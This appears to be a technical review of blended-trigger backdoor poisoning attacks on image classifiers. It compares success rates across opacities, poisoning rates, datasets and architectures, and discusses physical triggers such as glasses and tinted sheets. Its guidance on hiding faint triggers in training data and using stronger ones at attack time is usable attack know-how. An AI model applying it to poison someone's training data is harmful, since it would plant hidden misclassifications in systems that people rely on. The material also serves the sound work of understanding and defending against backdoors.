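The network can probably learn the overlay and still classify ordinary pictures well partly because it has spare capacity. A network such as ResNet-18 has millions of weights, far more than the number of pictures in CIFAR-10, so it can fit an extra rule without losing much accuracy on ordinary pictures. In 2021 work cited by Wang and colleagues, Manoj and Blum measured how much backdoor data a model can memorise and showed that linear models with more weights than they need can memorise more and are easier to attack.

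The network also needs few examples to learn the extra rule. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that altering 250 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to make a model misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger.

The overlay interferes little with the main task because ordinary pictures rarely contain anything like it. The network can put weight on a direction in which clean photographs barely vary with almost no effect on their scores. By the same reasoning, a fainter training trigger should reduce clean accuracy slightly more, because the poisoned images look more like ordinary ones with wrong labels. Lin and colleagues found a small loss of this kind, below 2 percentage points, which tended to be larger when the training trigger was fainter.

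### Why noise can be harder to learn than a cartoon

The theory fits poorly when the pattern is random noise. On CIFAR-10, with the same opacity of 0.07 in training and testing, Lin and colleagues measured a success rate of 78.77% for the cartoon but only 12.60% for noise. At 0.1 the rates were nearly equal, at 89.85% and 88.31%. The simple formula gives the noise pattern a ratio of about 4.6 at 0.07. At that ratio, a detector that knows the pattern would be wrong only about 1% of the time, but the network evidently did far worse.

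Contrast might explain some of the gap. The formula depends on the pattern's spread, and a picture that is half black and half white has a spread of 127.5 levels, 1.7 times that of the noise. A cartoon with enough contrast at 0.07 would therefore have the same ratio as noise at 0.12.

The statistics of natural photographs, on the other hand, should favour a random-noise trigger over a cartoon. According to *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), broad, gradual changes in brightness and colour account for most of the variation in ordinary pictures, and the share falls steeply as the detail gets finer. Random noise contains plenty of the fine detail in which clean pictures vary least, while a cartoon with large flat areas contains much less. If low variation alone determined how well a trigger works, noise should work at a lower opacity than a cartoon of equal contrast.

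How networks learn may outweigh this advantage, but that is conjecture. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed that networks first learn "low-frequency" functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same tendency in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The frequency of a function is different from the fineness of detail in a picture, so these results alone don't show that networks learn coarse patterns before fine ones. *Spectral Bias in Practice* did link the two by finding that the bias was sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images, but it did not study backdoors.

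The design of convolutional networks suggests a more specific explanation. A filter that detects a piece of the cartoon's outline can find similar edges elsewhere in the cartoon. Random noise has no such repetition, so a filter tuned to one small area of it is of little use in the next. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels also halves the noise pattern's spread, from 74 to 37 levels, but leaves a flat area of the cartoon unchanged. If the training program shifts pictures at random, even by one pixel, the shifted noise no longer matches the original, but the shifted cartoon mostly does.

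This would also fit the results of Flynn and colleagues. In natural photographs, the directions of least variation tend to look like fine, regular ripples. A filter can match regular ripples all over the picture, so a network may learn them easily even though they are fine. Random noise might then be harder to learn because it is irregular. Comparing a fine regular grid with random noise at equal contrast and opacity would test this.

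On CelebA, the difference between the noise and cartoon triggers almost disappears. At an opacity of 0.03, noise succeeded on 99.04% of triggered images and the cartoon on 99.36%. The larger pictures and greater number of poisoned images may have given the network enough evidence to learn either pattern.

### What the network learns first

If the trigger is such a consistent clue, the network should pick it up early in training. Li and colleagues reported this in 2021, in the paper that introduced the Anti-Backdoor Learning defence. They followed the training loss of individual pictures and found that the network learned the poisoned ones faster, according to *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *DLP* (2024) describes a similar result on CIFAR-10 for a patch attack and a clean-label attack. Early in training,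 the network's predictions matched the given labels for a larger share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. *DLP* attributes this to the backdoor requiring only one link, from the trigger to the target label, and to attackers tending to pick patterns that are easy to learn.

Poisoned images tend to end training with a lower loss than clean ones, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean images reach a loss just as low, so no fixed cutoff separates the two groups perfectly.

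Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 passes through the data, testing six attacks that included blended triggers. During training, they estimated the mutual information between the input picture and the output of the last hidden layer, which is the last intermediate stage of the network's calculation. Mutual information is high if the layer's output reveals a lot about which picture went in, and zero if it reveals nothing. They added a little random noise to the layers' outputs because the standard estimate is meaningless for a network without randomness.

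The blended images quickly formed a tight cluster in the last hidden layer, separate from the genuine pictures of the target class. By the end of training, the layer kept almost no information about what each blended image showed, so it represented a blended frog and a blended lorry in much the same way. Images with patch triggers also formed a separate cluster, but it later split into smaller groups according to what the pictures showed. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a blend disturbs the whole picture, while a patch leaves most of it intact.

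The main experiment poisoned 10% of each class and relabeled all those images as the target class. That label then covered 5,000 poisoned images and 4,500 clean ones, so more than half its images carried the trigger, which must have made the trigger easier to learn. Even at a poisoning rate of 1%, the information about blended images fell almost to zero.

Very faint overlays seem to reverse the order in which a network learns poisoned and ordinary images. Lin and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags the pictures whose loss falls fastest early in training, on CIFAR-10 with blended triggers. It found 95.04% of the 2,500 poisoned images at a training opacity of 0.3, but only about 0.3% at 0.05. To reach the higher rate, it had to flag at least 2,376 of the 50,000 training pictures, or nearly 5%. If it flagged as many at 0.05, random picking would have found nearly 5% of the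 poisoned images, more than ten times what the method found. The network was therefore probably learning the faint poisoned images later than most ordinary pictures. It still learned them well enough for the backdoor to work on 94.12% of triggered images when the attackers raised the test opacity to 0.2.

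## How success depends on opacity in training and in use

An attacker can set the opacity of a blended trigger separately for the poisoned training images, which people may inspect, and for the triggered images submitted after training, which often nobody looks at. The attacker can therefore use a low opacity in training and a higher one in use, but this helps only if a network that has learned a faint pattern also responds to a stronger copy of it.

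Chen and colleagues designed the original attack so that opacity could differ between training and use, and gave the two opacities separate symbols. Many later researchers used one fixed trigger for both stages. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed that such attacks are vulnerable when the trigger in the test images differs from the one in training, and they explored using this weakness for defence. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers came to believe that an exact match is best for the attacker. However, measurements show that raising the opacity after training usually helps the attack, while lowering it usually ruins it.

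### The face-recognition tests of 2017

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on the DeepID network, with around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. They trained it for 450 passes through the data and kept the version that was most accurate on a test set of ten photographs per person. Without poisoning, that accuracy was 97.83%. To measure an attack's success, they blended the pattern into every face in the clean collection and counted the images that the network gave the target label with a probability above 0.85. A random guess among 1,283 names would pick the target less than once in a thousand tries, so even a 3% success rate suggests that the network learned something about the pattern.

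The table gives selected results. A dash marks a combination that they did not report.

| Pattern | Training opacity | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test opacity 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26% | 37.26% | 83.00% | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13% | 92.96% | 99.89% | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59% | 94.01% | 99.92% | – |
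| Cartoon | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73% | 24.20% | 75.44% | – |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 577 | 97.61% | 83.69% | 99.61% | – |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22% | 94.19% | 99.99% | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81% | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 97.49% | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91% | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82% | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
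| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73% | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72% | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

In every row, success rises with the test opacity. With 115 poisoned images and the cartoon at an opacity of 0.02 in training, raising the test opacity from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the success rate from 37.26% to 83.00%. At full opacity, where the input is the pattern alone, the poisoned models always gave the target label.

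Chen and colleagues summarize the experiment with the 97.43% success rate in the noise rows. Reaching that rate requires a test opacity of 0.5, at which half of every pixel value comes from the noise and anyone looking at the picture would notice it. Their claim that the pattern is hard to notice therefore applies to the training images in that setting, but not to the images that trigger the backdoor. With the noise at 0.2 in both training and use, an opacity the researchers judged still hard to notice, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of 53.74%.

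The cartoon rows have a similar limitation, because the lowest test opacity was 0.1 and the training opacities were 0.02 and 0.05. The results show that a network trained on a cartoon at 0.02 can recognise it at 0.1 or 0.2, but not whether it can do so when the test opacity is also 0.02.

The noise rows also suggest that the best training opacity depends on the number of poisoned images. At a test opacity of 0.2, training on 115 images with noise at 0.2 gave a success rate of 53.74%, compared with 38.48% for noise at 0.1. With 577 images, the fainter training trigger did better, at 85.92% compared with 75.02%. This fits the formula of Flynn and colleagues, in which the best training strength falls as the share of poisoned images rises. However, chance may have played a part. When the cartoon trigger was tested at an opacity of 0.1, the better of the two training opacities changed each time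 the researchers increased the number of poisoned images, with gaps of up to 13 points and no obvious reason.

Poisoning reduced clean accuracy only slightly until the attack was large. With 1,154 poisoned images, accuracy fell to 95.59% for the cartoon trigger at 0.02 opacity but only to 97.22% at 0.05, and the noise trigger showed the same ordering. In the researchers' ten runs of a different attack, with only five poisoned images each, clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, which gives an idea of the ordinary variation. The drop of more than two points is well outside that range, though a company without a clean model for comparison might not recognise it as a drop.

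The trigger in those ten runs was a single photograph of a face. The network assigned the target label to every triggered image with almost complete confidence. Five poisoned images were enough because the trigger filled the whole picture at full strength and the network only had to memorise one photograph. A faint overlay has to work on any face, and the full-image DeepID tests used at least 115 poisoned images.

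### The opacity grid of 2025

The 2017 tests covered too few combinations of training and test opacity to show what happens when the test trigger is much fainter than the training trigger. Lin and colleagues tested each of their models at nine opacities from 0.01 to 0.3, including the one used in its training. In their two grids for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one for the cartoon and one for noise, the poisoning rate was 5% and a failed attack scores about 10%. The success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from DeepID, where a failed attack scored close to zero and each success had to pass the 0.85 threshold.

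The table shows part of the two grids.

| Training opacity | Cartoon at test opacity 0.1 | Cartoon at 0.2 | Cartoon at 0.3 | Noise at test opacity 0.1 | Noise at 0.2 | Noise at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.48% | 15.52% | 37.92% | 10.54% | 9.13% | 5.44% |
| 0.03 | 15.93% | 32.64% | 56.39% | 11.16% | 11.58% | 11.61% |
| 0.05 | 82.24% | 94.12% | 88.54% | 12.65% | 16.42% | 17.64% |
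| 0.07 | 94.14% | 99.32% | 98.95% | 14.96% | 31.75% | 46.31% |
| 0.1 | 89.85% | 99.80% | 99.98% | 88.31% | 98.78% | 98.07% |
| 0.2 | 21.13% | 99.37% | 100% | 12.31% | 99.69% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 10.19% | 56.20% | 99.89% | 10.72% | 73.79% | 99.98% |

The cartoon trigger, trained at opacity 0.1 and tested at 0.3, succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images. When it was trained at 0.3 and tested at 0.1, it succeeded on 10.19%, which is chance level. The noise trigger succeeded on 98.07% and 10.72% in the same two tests. Lin and colleagues call the first case generalisation and the second overfitting, meaning the model has tied its response too closely to the strong trigger it saw in training.

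Matching the training opacity to the test opacity does not always give the highest success rate. When tested at 0.1, the cartoon did slightly better after training at 0.07 (94.14%) than after training at 0.1 (89.85%). As training opacity increases, success at this test opacity rises to a peak slightly below the matching opacity, then falls.

The rule has exceptions close to the point where the network stops learning the pattern. For noise at a test opacity of 0.07, training at 0.1 gave 52.35% success and training at 0.07 gave only 12.60%, because the network had learned very little from noise at 0.07. Success doesn't always rise with the test opacity either, although it did in every setting that Chen and colleagues tested. After training on the cartoon at 0.05, success peaked at 94.12% for a test opacity of 0.2 and fell to 88.54% at 0.3, possibly because a strong overlay also damages the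 photograph and can push it towards some other class. The first noise row supports this explanation, because the network had learned no working backdoor there and stronger noise made it choose the target label less often than chance.

Because of this asymmetry, a defender who finds a suspicious overlay in the training pictures can understate the danger by testing the model at the same opacity. For the cartoon at 0.05, such a test gives a success rate of 46.07%, less than half the rate at 0.2.

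Mismatches can also arise unintentionally. Lin and colleagues note that image compression, resizing, noise removal and changes in lighting can all alter a trigger before it reaches the model. If such processing weakened the cartoon from 0.3 to 0.2 opacity, a model trained at 0.3 would respond to it only 56.20% of the time, while one trained at 0.1 would hardly be affected.

### Why a faint training trigger carries over to a strong one

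A simplified explanation fits most of the grid. Suppose the network computes a trigger score that rises with the overlay's opacity, and outputs the target label once the score passes a threshold. Training must set the threshold between the scores of clean images, where the opacity is 0, and those of poisoned images. Any test trigger more opaque than the training trigger therefore also passes. A fainter one passes only if its score is still above the threshold, and nothing in the training data forces the threshold low enough to ensure that.

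Linear interpolation between the measured points (our calculation, not the paper's) gives a rough estimate of the test opacity at which the attack succeeds on half the triggered images. For the cartoon, this threshold is about 0.07 after training at an opacity of 0.1, 0.12 after training at 0.2, and 0.19 after training at 0.3. The values for noise are nearly the same, at 0.07, 0.13 and 0.18. For both patterns, the threshold is 60% to 70% of the training opacity when that opacity is 0.1 or higher. Clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1 in these experiments, which might explain why the threshold is closer to the training opacity than to zero.

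Lin and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside models with patch triggers. They used an existing method to find the neurons altered by the backdoor, then compared those neurons' outputs for clean and triggered images at test opacities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The outputs differed more at higher test opacities. The difference was smaller in a model trained with an opaque patch than in one trained with the patch at 0.4 opacity. This agrees with the previous section's explanation that a model needs less weight on a strong trigger to classify its poisoned images correctly.

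The backdoor carries over to a stronger overlay because the pattern is the same, only with larger values. This also holds for the striped SIG trigger. On CIFAR-10, stripes with a strength of 10 levels in training and 20 in testing succeeded on 96.51% of images, whereas 20 in training and 10 in testing succeeded on 19.77%. Enlarging a patch, however, moves its edges and details to other pixels. On CelebA, a model trained with a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide responded to 99.79% of test images with the same patch, but to only 34.11% when the bomb was 24 pixels wide, which is little better than a failed attack on that dataset. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to the small overlap between the two patches.

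Apart from such cases, they found broadly the same asymmetry on three other datasets and with six other kinds of trigger. *Lilith* (2026) concludes from studies of size and opacity that a backdoor does not need an exact visual copy of its trigger.

### The floor below which little is learned

A network trained on a very faint trigger responds to stronger versions only if it learned the faint one. In the CIFAR-10 grid, the cartoon trigger needed a training opacity of about 0.05 to be learned. With training at 0.03, the attack succeeded on at most 56.39% of images, even at a test opacity of 0.3. The noise trigger needed a higher training opacity, and its success rose more abruptly. Training at 0.07 gave success rates of 14.96% at a test opacity of 0.1 and 46.31% at 0.3, while training at 0.1 gave 88.31% and 98.07%.

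Results at the lowest training opacities are hard to interpret. The model trained with the cartoon at an opacity of 0.01 still gave the target label to 37.92% of images at a test opacity of 0.3. It may have learned the pattern weakly, or a cartoon that strong may make some images look more like the target class. Testing a model without a backdoor on the same images would separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues also warn that results for weak triggers can fluctuate because training on them is unstable.

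The same pattern can have a different floor in different setups. In the DeepID tests, 115 faces with the cartoon at a training opacity of 0.02 gave 83.00% success at a test opacity of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 pictures with the cartoon at a training opacity of 0.03 gave only 32.64% at the same test opacity. Image size explains little of the difference. DeepID's pictures are somewhat larger, but the lower training opacity offsets that advantage, so the simple detector from the previous section has almost the same signal-to-noise ratio in both cases.

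The photographs themselves may explain more. The faces are aligned, so eyes and mouths fall in roughly the same places, and the pictures probably vary less than CIFAR-10's pictures of cats, ships and lorries. A network that has to tell 1,283 people apart must also respond to small differences. Neither study tested these explanations, so a floor measured on one dataset is weak evidence of the opacity at which another classifier would be safe.

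### Mixing strong and weak patches

Lin and colleagues also combined two training opacities in a single attack, but with a square patch instead of an overlay. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, half with a strong patch and half with the patch at 0.1 opacity, then tested the model at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1 and recorded its lowest success rate. Models trained at a single opacity between 0.4 and 1 did not respond to the faintest patch, so their lowest rates were at most 10.61%, which is about chance. Training with a mix of 0.7 and 0.1 raised the lowest rate to 92.77%.

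Lin and colleagues' abstract for the USENIX Security Symposium attributes the 92.77% to a mix of 1.0 and 0.1. The table in the paper and the detailed results behind it both give 66.98% for that mix, so the abstract is probably wrong.

The network learned almost nothing when trained only on the patch at 0.1 opacity. With the same poisoning rate as the mixture, its attack success rate was at most 16.43% across all test opacities. Presumably, the stronger copies in the mixture helped the network find the pattern, and the faint ones then lowered the opacity needed to trigger the attack. A full-image overlay might behave the same way, but the experiment doesn't test one.

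### Glasses and plastic sheets

The gap between training and test opacity is widest when the attacker uses a real object, which the camera records at full opacity. Chen and colleagues first simulated this by blending pictures of glasses into the poisoned faces at an opacity of 0.2 and pasting them at full opacity onto the test faces. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%.

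Black-framed reading glasses did much worse. With 57 poisoned images, the attack using large frames succeeded on only 7.25% of test faces. With 115 images, the attack using medium frames reached 22.13%. Opaque medium frames in training had given around 90% with 57 images, so the shape of the frames was not the only problem. Lowering the training opacity to 0.2 gave the network too little to learn from, because only the few pixels under a thin frame changed, and only faintly, in a few dozen pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face. They estimate that the black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images for the same success rate. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses they tested exceeded 90%.

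"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" reports in its abstract a success rate above 90% from around 50 poisoned images. That figure comes from experiments that used glasses as the trigger, not from overlays that cover the whole picture.

With real glasses, the evidence that a faint training trigger works is weaker, because every training set also included 20 photographs of the glasses at full strength. For two of the five volunteers, 20 photographs and 20 faint edited images were enough for the attack to succeed on all five test pictures in sunglasses. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images in total. Reading glasses were again less effective, but after 80 poisoned images they worked at least 20% of the time for every volunteer.

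Each volunteer had only five test pictures per pair of glasses, so a 20% success rate means one photograph. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works from at least one angle for everyone, which may be enough for an attacker who can make several attempts. Some of the successful pictures showed little more than the side of the glasses. On VGG-Face, the 20 real photographs were enough, without the faint edits, for one volunteer to reach 100% with the reading glasses. In DeepID, opaque edits also gave higher success rates than faint ones and needed fewer poisoned images, so making the edits harder to see weakened the backdoor.

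Lin and colleagues tried to reproduce an overlay across the whole picture by placing translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities in front of the camera. The models had learned their triggers from digitally edited pictures. As in the digital tests, the attack worked when the sheet was more opaque than the training trigger and failed when it was less opaque. The researchers show example pictures but give no success rates for the sheets, saying only that physical attacks generally succeeded less often than digital ones.

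A plain pink sheet has no outlines or fine detail to blur, so it avoids the focusing problem of a printed film. But it is much simpler than a cartoon or a field of noise, and the test does not show that either of those would work as triggers in front of a lens. An attacker who uses a uniform tint also risks having coloured light or a dirty lens set off the backdoor by accident.

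## Success rates on standard image classifiers

Tajalli and colleagues found that a blended trigger succeeded on about 99% or more of images from the usual test datasets when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, success ranged from about 73% to 95%, depending on the dataset. Clean accuracy barely changed at either rate. The BackdoorBench benchmark gives almost the same result for CIFAR-10 at 5%. Published results agree less well when few images are poisoned, partly because research groups train their models and count successes differently.

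### What a success rate counts

A test picture that already belongs to the target class should get the target label without any trigger. Researchers who include such pictures give even a useless attack some credit. If there are $K$ equally large classes and the model still recognises the target class perfectly, a success rate of $s$ on the other classes becomes

$$s_{\text{reported}} = \frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)s$$

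With ten classes, 0% becomes 10%, 50% becomes 55%, and 99% becomes 99.1%. The choice therefore matters for weak attacks on datasets with few classes, but it hardly matters for strong attacks.

BackdoorBench leaves out pictures from the target class, as one of its results shows. After a failed repair, a CIFAR-10 model scored 10% on ordinary pictures and 0% on attack success, but 11.11% on the true labels of triggered images. A model that gives every picture the same wrong label would score exactly one ninth if the triggered images came from only nine of the ten classes. Tajalli and colleagues must also leave out the target class, because one failed attack on a ten-class dataset scored only 0.565%. Lin and colleagues probably kept it in, because their failed attacks scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used every face in their collection, but with 1,283 people this changes the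 result by less than a tenth of a point.

The pattern, the opacity and the training program also differ between studies. Two groups can get different success rates from identical poisoned files if only one of them randomly crops and mirrors its training pictures. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions to such differences and to the difficulty of reproducing other people's methods. This enlarged edition of their benchmark runs 20 attacks and 32 defences on four datasets and four networks at five poisoning rates, with 11,492 combinations in total.

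The detailed blended-trigger results below come from the supplement to the 2022 edition. Wu and colleagues used the Hello Kitty cartoon at an opacity of 0.2. They did not tune each attack separately for every dataset and network, arguing that the search would take too many resources and that sensitivity to settings is part of a method's performance. Their figures are therefore for one reasonable version of the attack, and a tuned version might do better.

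### Four datasets and two poisoning rates

Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, with 200 passes through each dataset. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They shrank the Imagenette pictures to 80 by 80 pixels. The table compares the blended trigger with a patch trigger.

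| Measurement | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, blended, 5% poisoned | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.38% | 98.9% |
| Success, patch, 5% poisoned | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Success, blended, 0.3% poisoned | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.22% | 73.5% |
| Success, patch, 0.3% poisoned | 100% | 99.8% | 94.04% | 86.7% |
| Clean accuracy, no poisoning | 94.7% | 73.3% | 59.21% | 87.7% |
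| Clean accuracy, blended, 5% poisoned | 94.3% | 72.4% | 58.24% | 88.6% |
| Clean accuracy, patch, 5% poisoned | 94.5% | 72.9% | 58.37% | 88.3% |
| Clean accuracy, blended, 0.3% poisoned | 94.8% | 73.6% | 58.74% | 88.6% |
| Clean accuracy, patch, 0.3% poisoned | 94.7% | 73.5% | 59.12% | 88.1% |

The paper gives the opacity only in its supplementary material, but its image measurements suggest it was 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel value was between 0.191 and 0.2, and a blend can't change a value by more than its opacity. BackdoorBench also sets the opacity to 0.2, and Tajalli and colleagues used its code for this attack.

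At a 5% poisoning rate, the blended and patch triggers are almost equally effective. When the rate is reduced to 0.3%, the blended trigger's success rate falls by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and about 25 on Imagenette, while the patch's doesn't change on CIFAR-10 and falls by about 13 points on Imagenette.

The number of poisoned images probably explains much of the drop on Imagenette. A rate of 0.3% means 150 images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 300 in Tiny-ImageNet, but fewer than 30 in Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training images. Those few images still produced a success rate of 73.5%. The number of poisoned images alone doesn't explain the differences among the other datasets, because Tiny-ImageNet had twice as many as CIFAR-10 but a lower success rate. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and the unpoisoned model classifies only 59% of its images correctly, so the network may have had more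 trouble separating the pattern from everything else it was learning.

When a dataset has many classes, the 5% rate can leave the target label with more poisoned images than genuine ones. CIFAR-100 has 500 genuine training pictures per class, so the target label would cover 2,500 poisoned images and 500 genuine ones. In Tiny-ImageNet, poisoned images would outnumber genuine ones ten to one. An attack at this rate shows that the network can learn the pattern, but anyone who opened the target label's folder would find mostly pictures from other classes.

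The largest drop in clean accuracy from the blended attack was just under 1 percentage point, on Tiny-ImageNet at 5%. On Imagenette, both blended models were 0.9 points more accurate than the unpoisoned one. Poisoning has no obvious way to improve accuracy, so this gain is presumably chance, which suggests that differences of this size mean little. Tajalli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 models at 5% with four more random seeds to check the variation. Success and clean accuracy for the blended trigger varied by less than half a point, and changing the target class moved them by less than one point. They did not repeat the blended runs at 0.3%, where chance could plausibly have a larger effect.

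They also tested Adap-Blend, a variant that deliberately weakens the link between the pattern and the target label so that poisoned images are harder to identify by looking inside the trained model. The weaker link also made the attack less reliable. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 53.9% of triggered images at a 5% poisoning rate and 87.9% at 0.3%. On Imagenette, the higher poisoning rate worked better, with 94.9% success compared with 54.4% at the lower rate.

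### From 50 poisoned images to 5,000

The 2022 BackdoorBench results cover a wider range of poisoning rates on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18, a version of ResNet-18 that reorders the steps inside each block, for 100 epochs. Their patch was a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Success, blended | Clean accuracy, blended | Success, patch | Clean accuracy, patch |
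|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 56.11% | 93.80% | 1.23% | 93.61% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.30% | 93.68% | 50.06% | 93.76% |
| 1% | 500 | 94.88% | 93.76% | 74.73% | 93.14% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 99.62% | 93.67% | 88.74% | 92.64% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99.92% | 93.47% | 95.03% | 91.32% |

Increasing the number of poisoned images from 50 to 250 raises the blended trigger's success rate by about 37 points, and the next 4,750 images add fewer than 7. The blended models' clean accuracy falls by only a third of a point over the whole range.

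Wu and colleagues also counted how often the network forgot each training image, which means it predicted the image's given label after one pass through the training data but not after the next. At poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the network often forgot poisoned images more times than clean ones, while at 5% and 10% it often forgot them fewer times. With few poisoned examples, the backdoor seems to be unstable because updates from tens of thousands of clean images keep disturbing it before it is well established.

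The two groups got opposite results on which trigger is more effective. In BackdoorBench, the blended trigger outperforms the patch at every poisoning rate, and with 50 poisoned images it works more than half the time while the patch has no effect. Tajalli and colleagues found the patch more effective on all four datasets. Their patch reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, whereas BackdoorBench's reached only 50.06% with 250.

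Neither paper explains the gap, but the networks differ slightly, and Tajalli and colleagues trained for twice as long with a different learning schedule. The patch in BackdoorBench also touches the edge of the picture, so random cropping during training would often cut it off. Patch size affects the success rate too. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Wu and colleagues measured a success rate of 64.61% for a single white pixel and 97.87% for a 5-by-5 square. Whether blending is more or less effective than a patch therefore depends on the particular patch and training program.

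The blended results at 5% on CIFAR-10 are much more consistent, with three groups that used different training programs agreeing to within half a percentage point. Tajalli and colleagues report 99.8%, Wu and colleagues 99.62%, and Lin and colleagues 99.37% for the cartoon at an opacity of 0.2 in both training and testing.

Wu and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet at a 5% poisoning rate. Of their eight attacks, the blended trigger's success varied least across these datasets and the patch's varied most. They attribute the patch's recovery on Tiny-ImageNet to the larger patch they used there. The blended trigger does not seem as steady at low poisoning rates, since its success at 0.3% in Tajalli and colleagues' results differs by 21 percentage points between CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

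### Other kinds of network

The blended trigger also works on architectures other than ResNet. Tajalli and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on VGG16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, and on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. Wu and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16, a larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives these results, with a poisoning rate of 10% for ViT-B/16 and 5% for the others.

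| Network | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, blended | Success, blended | Success, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 93.50% | 93.43% | 99.66% | 100% |
| ViT-Small | 80.62% | 81.10% | 98.96% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 96.56% | 96.47% | 99.72% | 94.11% |

ViT-Small's clean accuracy is low, probably because it was trained from scratch on only 50,000 images and transformers generally need more data than convolutional networks. It still learned the overlay almost perfectly.

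Other faint triggers transferred less well to a transformer. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, fell from 98.5% on ResNet-18 to 22.12% on ViT-Small. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, fell from 99.8% to 3.47%. Both failed even though they assume a stronger attacker, one who controls the training process. A fixed overlay may be easier for a transformer to learn because it adds the same values at the same positions every time, whereas the effect of these distortions on the pixels depends on the picture.

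For ViT-B/16, Wu and colleagues blended the cartoon into the original 32-by-32-pixel images and then enlarged them to 224 by 224. The network therefore received a smoothly enlarged trigger, without the fine detail that an attacker could put into a large image.

They also ran the attacks on four more convolutional networks, VGG-19, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large. Attack success without a defence generally rose with the poisoning rate on all four, as it did on PreAct-ResNet18. None of these architectures alone seems to protect against a blended trigger, at least when the attacker can poison several percent of the data.

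### Retraining only the last layer

Many companies use transfer learning, which means they take a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own classes. The version that needs the least compute keeps all the existing layers fixed and trains only a new last layer. Poisoned images in the company's own data can then change how the last layer uses the earlier layers' output, but not how those earlier layers process a picture.

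Chen and colleagues tested this with VGG-Face, leaving its first 37 layers unchanged. Without poisoning, VGG-Face recognised 99.56% of the test faces and DeepID recognised 97.83%.

The cartoon trigger needed many more poisoned images on VGG-Face than on DeepID. With an opacity of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in testing, it took 1,154 poisoned images to reach a success rate of 92.70% on VGG-Face, while 230 gave 95.70% on DeepID. The random noise trigger needed far fewer on VGG-Face. With an opacity of 0.2 in training and 0.5 in testing, 11 poisoned images gave a success rate of 99.86%, compared with 97.43% from 115 images on DeepID. The researchers say that none of the VGG-Face attacks affected clean accuracy.

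The structure of the network suggests why the results could go both ways. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that the 37 fixed layers compute from a picture $x$. The last layer gives person $c$ the score

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$$

and training can change only the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$. Blending in the trigger changes the target person's score by

$$s_t(x') - s_t(x) = w_t \cdot \left(\phi(x') - \phi(x)\right)$$

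If the fixed layers filter the pattern out, the bracket is close to zero and the last layer has almost nothing to learn from. If the pattern shifts $\phi$ in roughly the same direction for every face, the last layer can learn that direction from a few examples.

VGG-Face's layers learned to tell people apart, so they may largely ignore a faint watermark unrelated to identity. Strong noise looks unlike anything in an ordinary collection of faces and may push every face towards the same unusual set of features. Chen and colleagues did not examine the features, so this explanation is conjecture.

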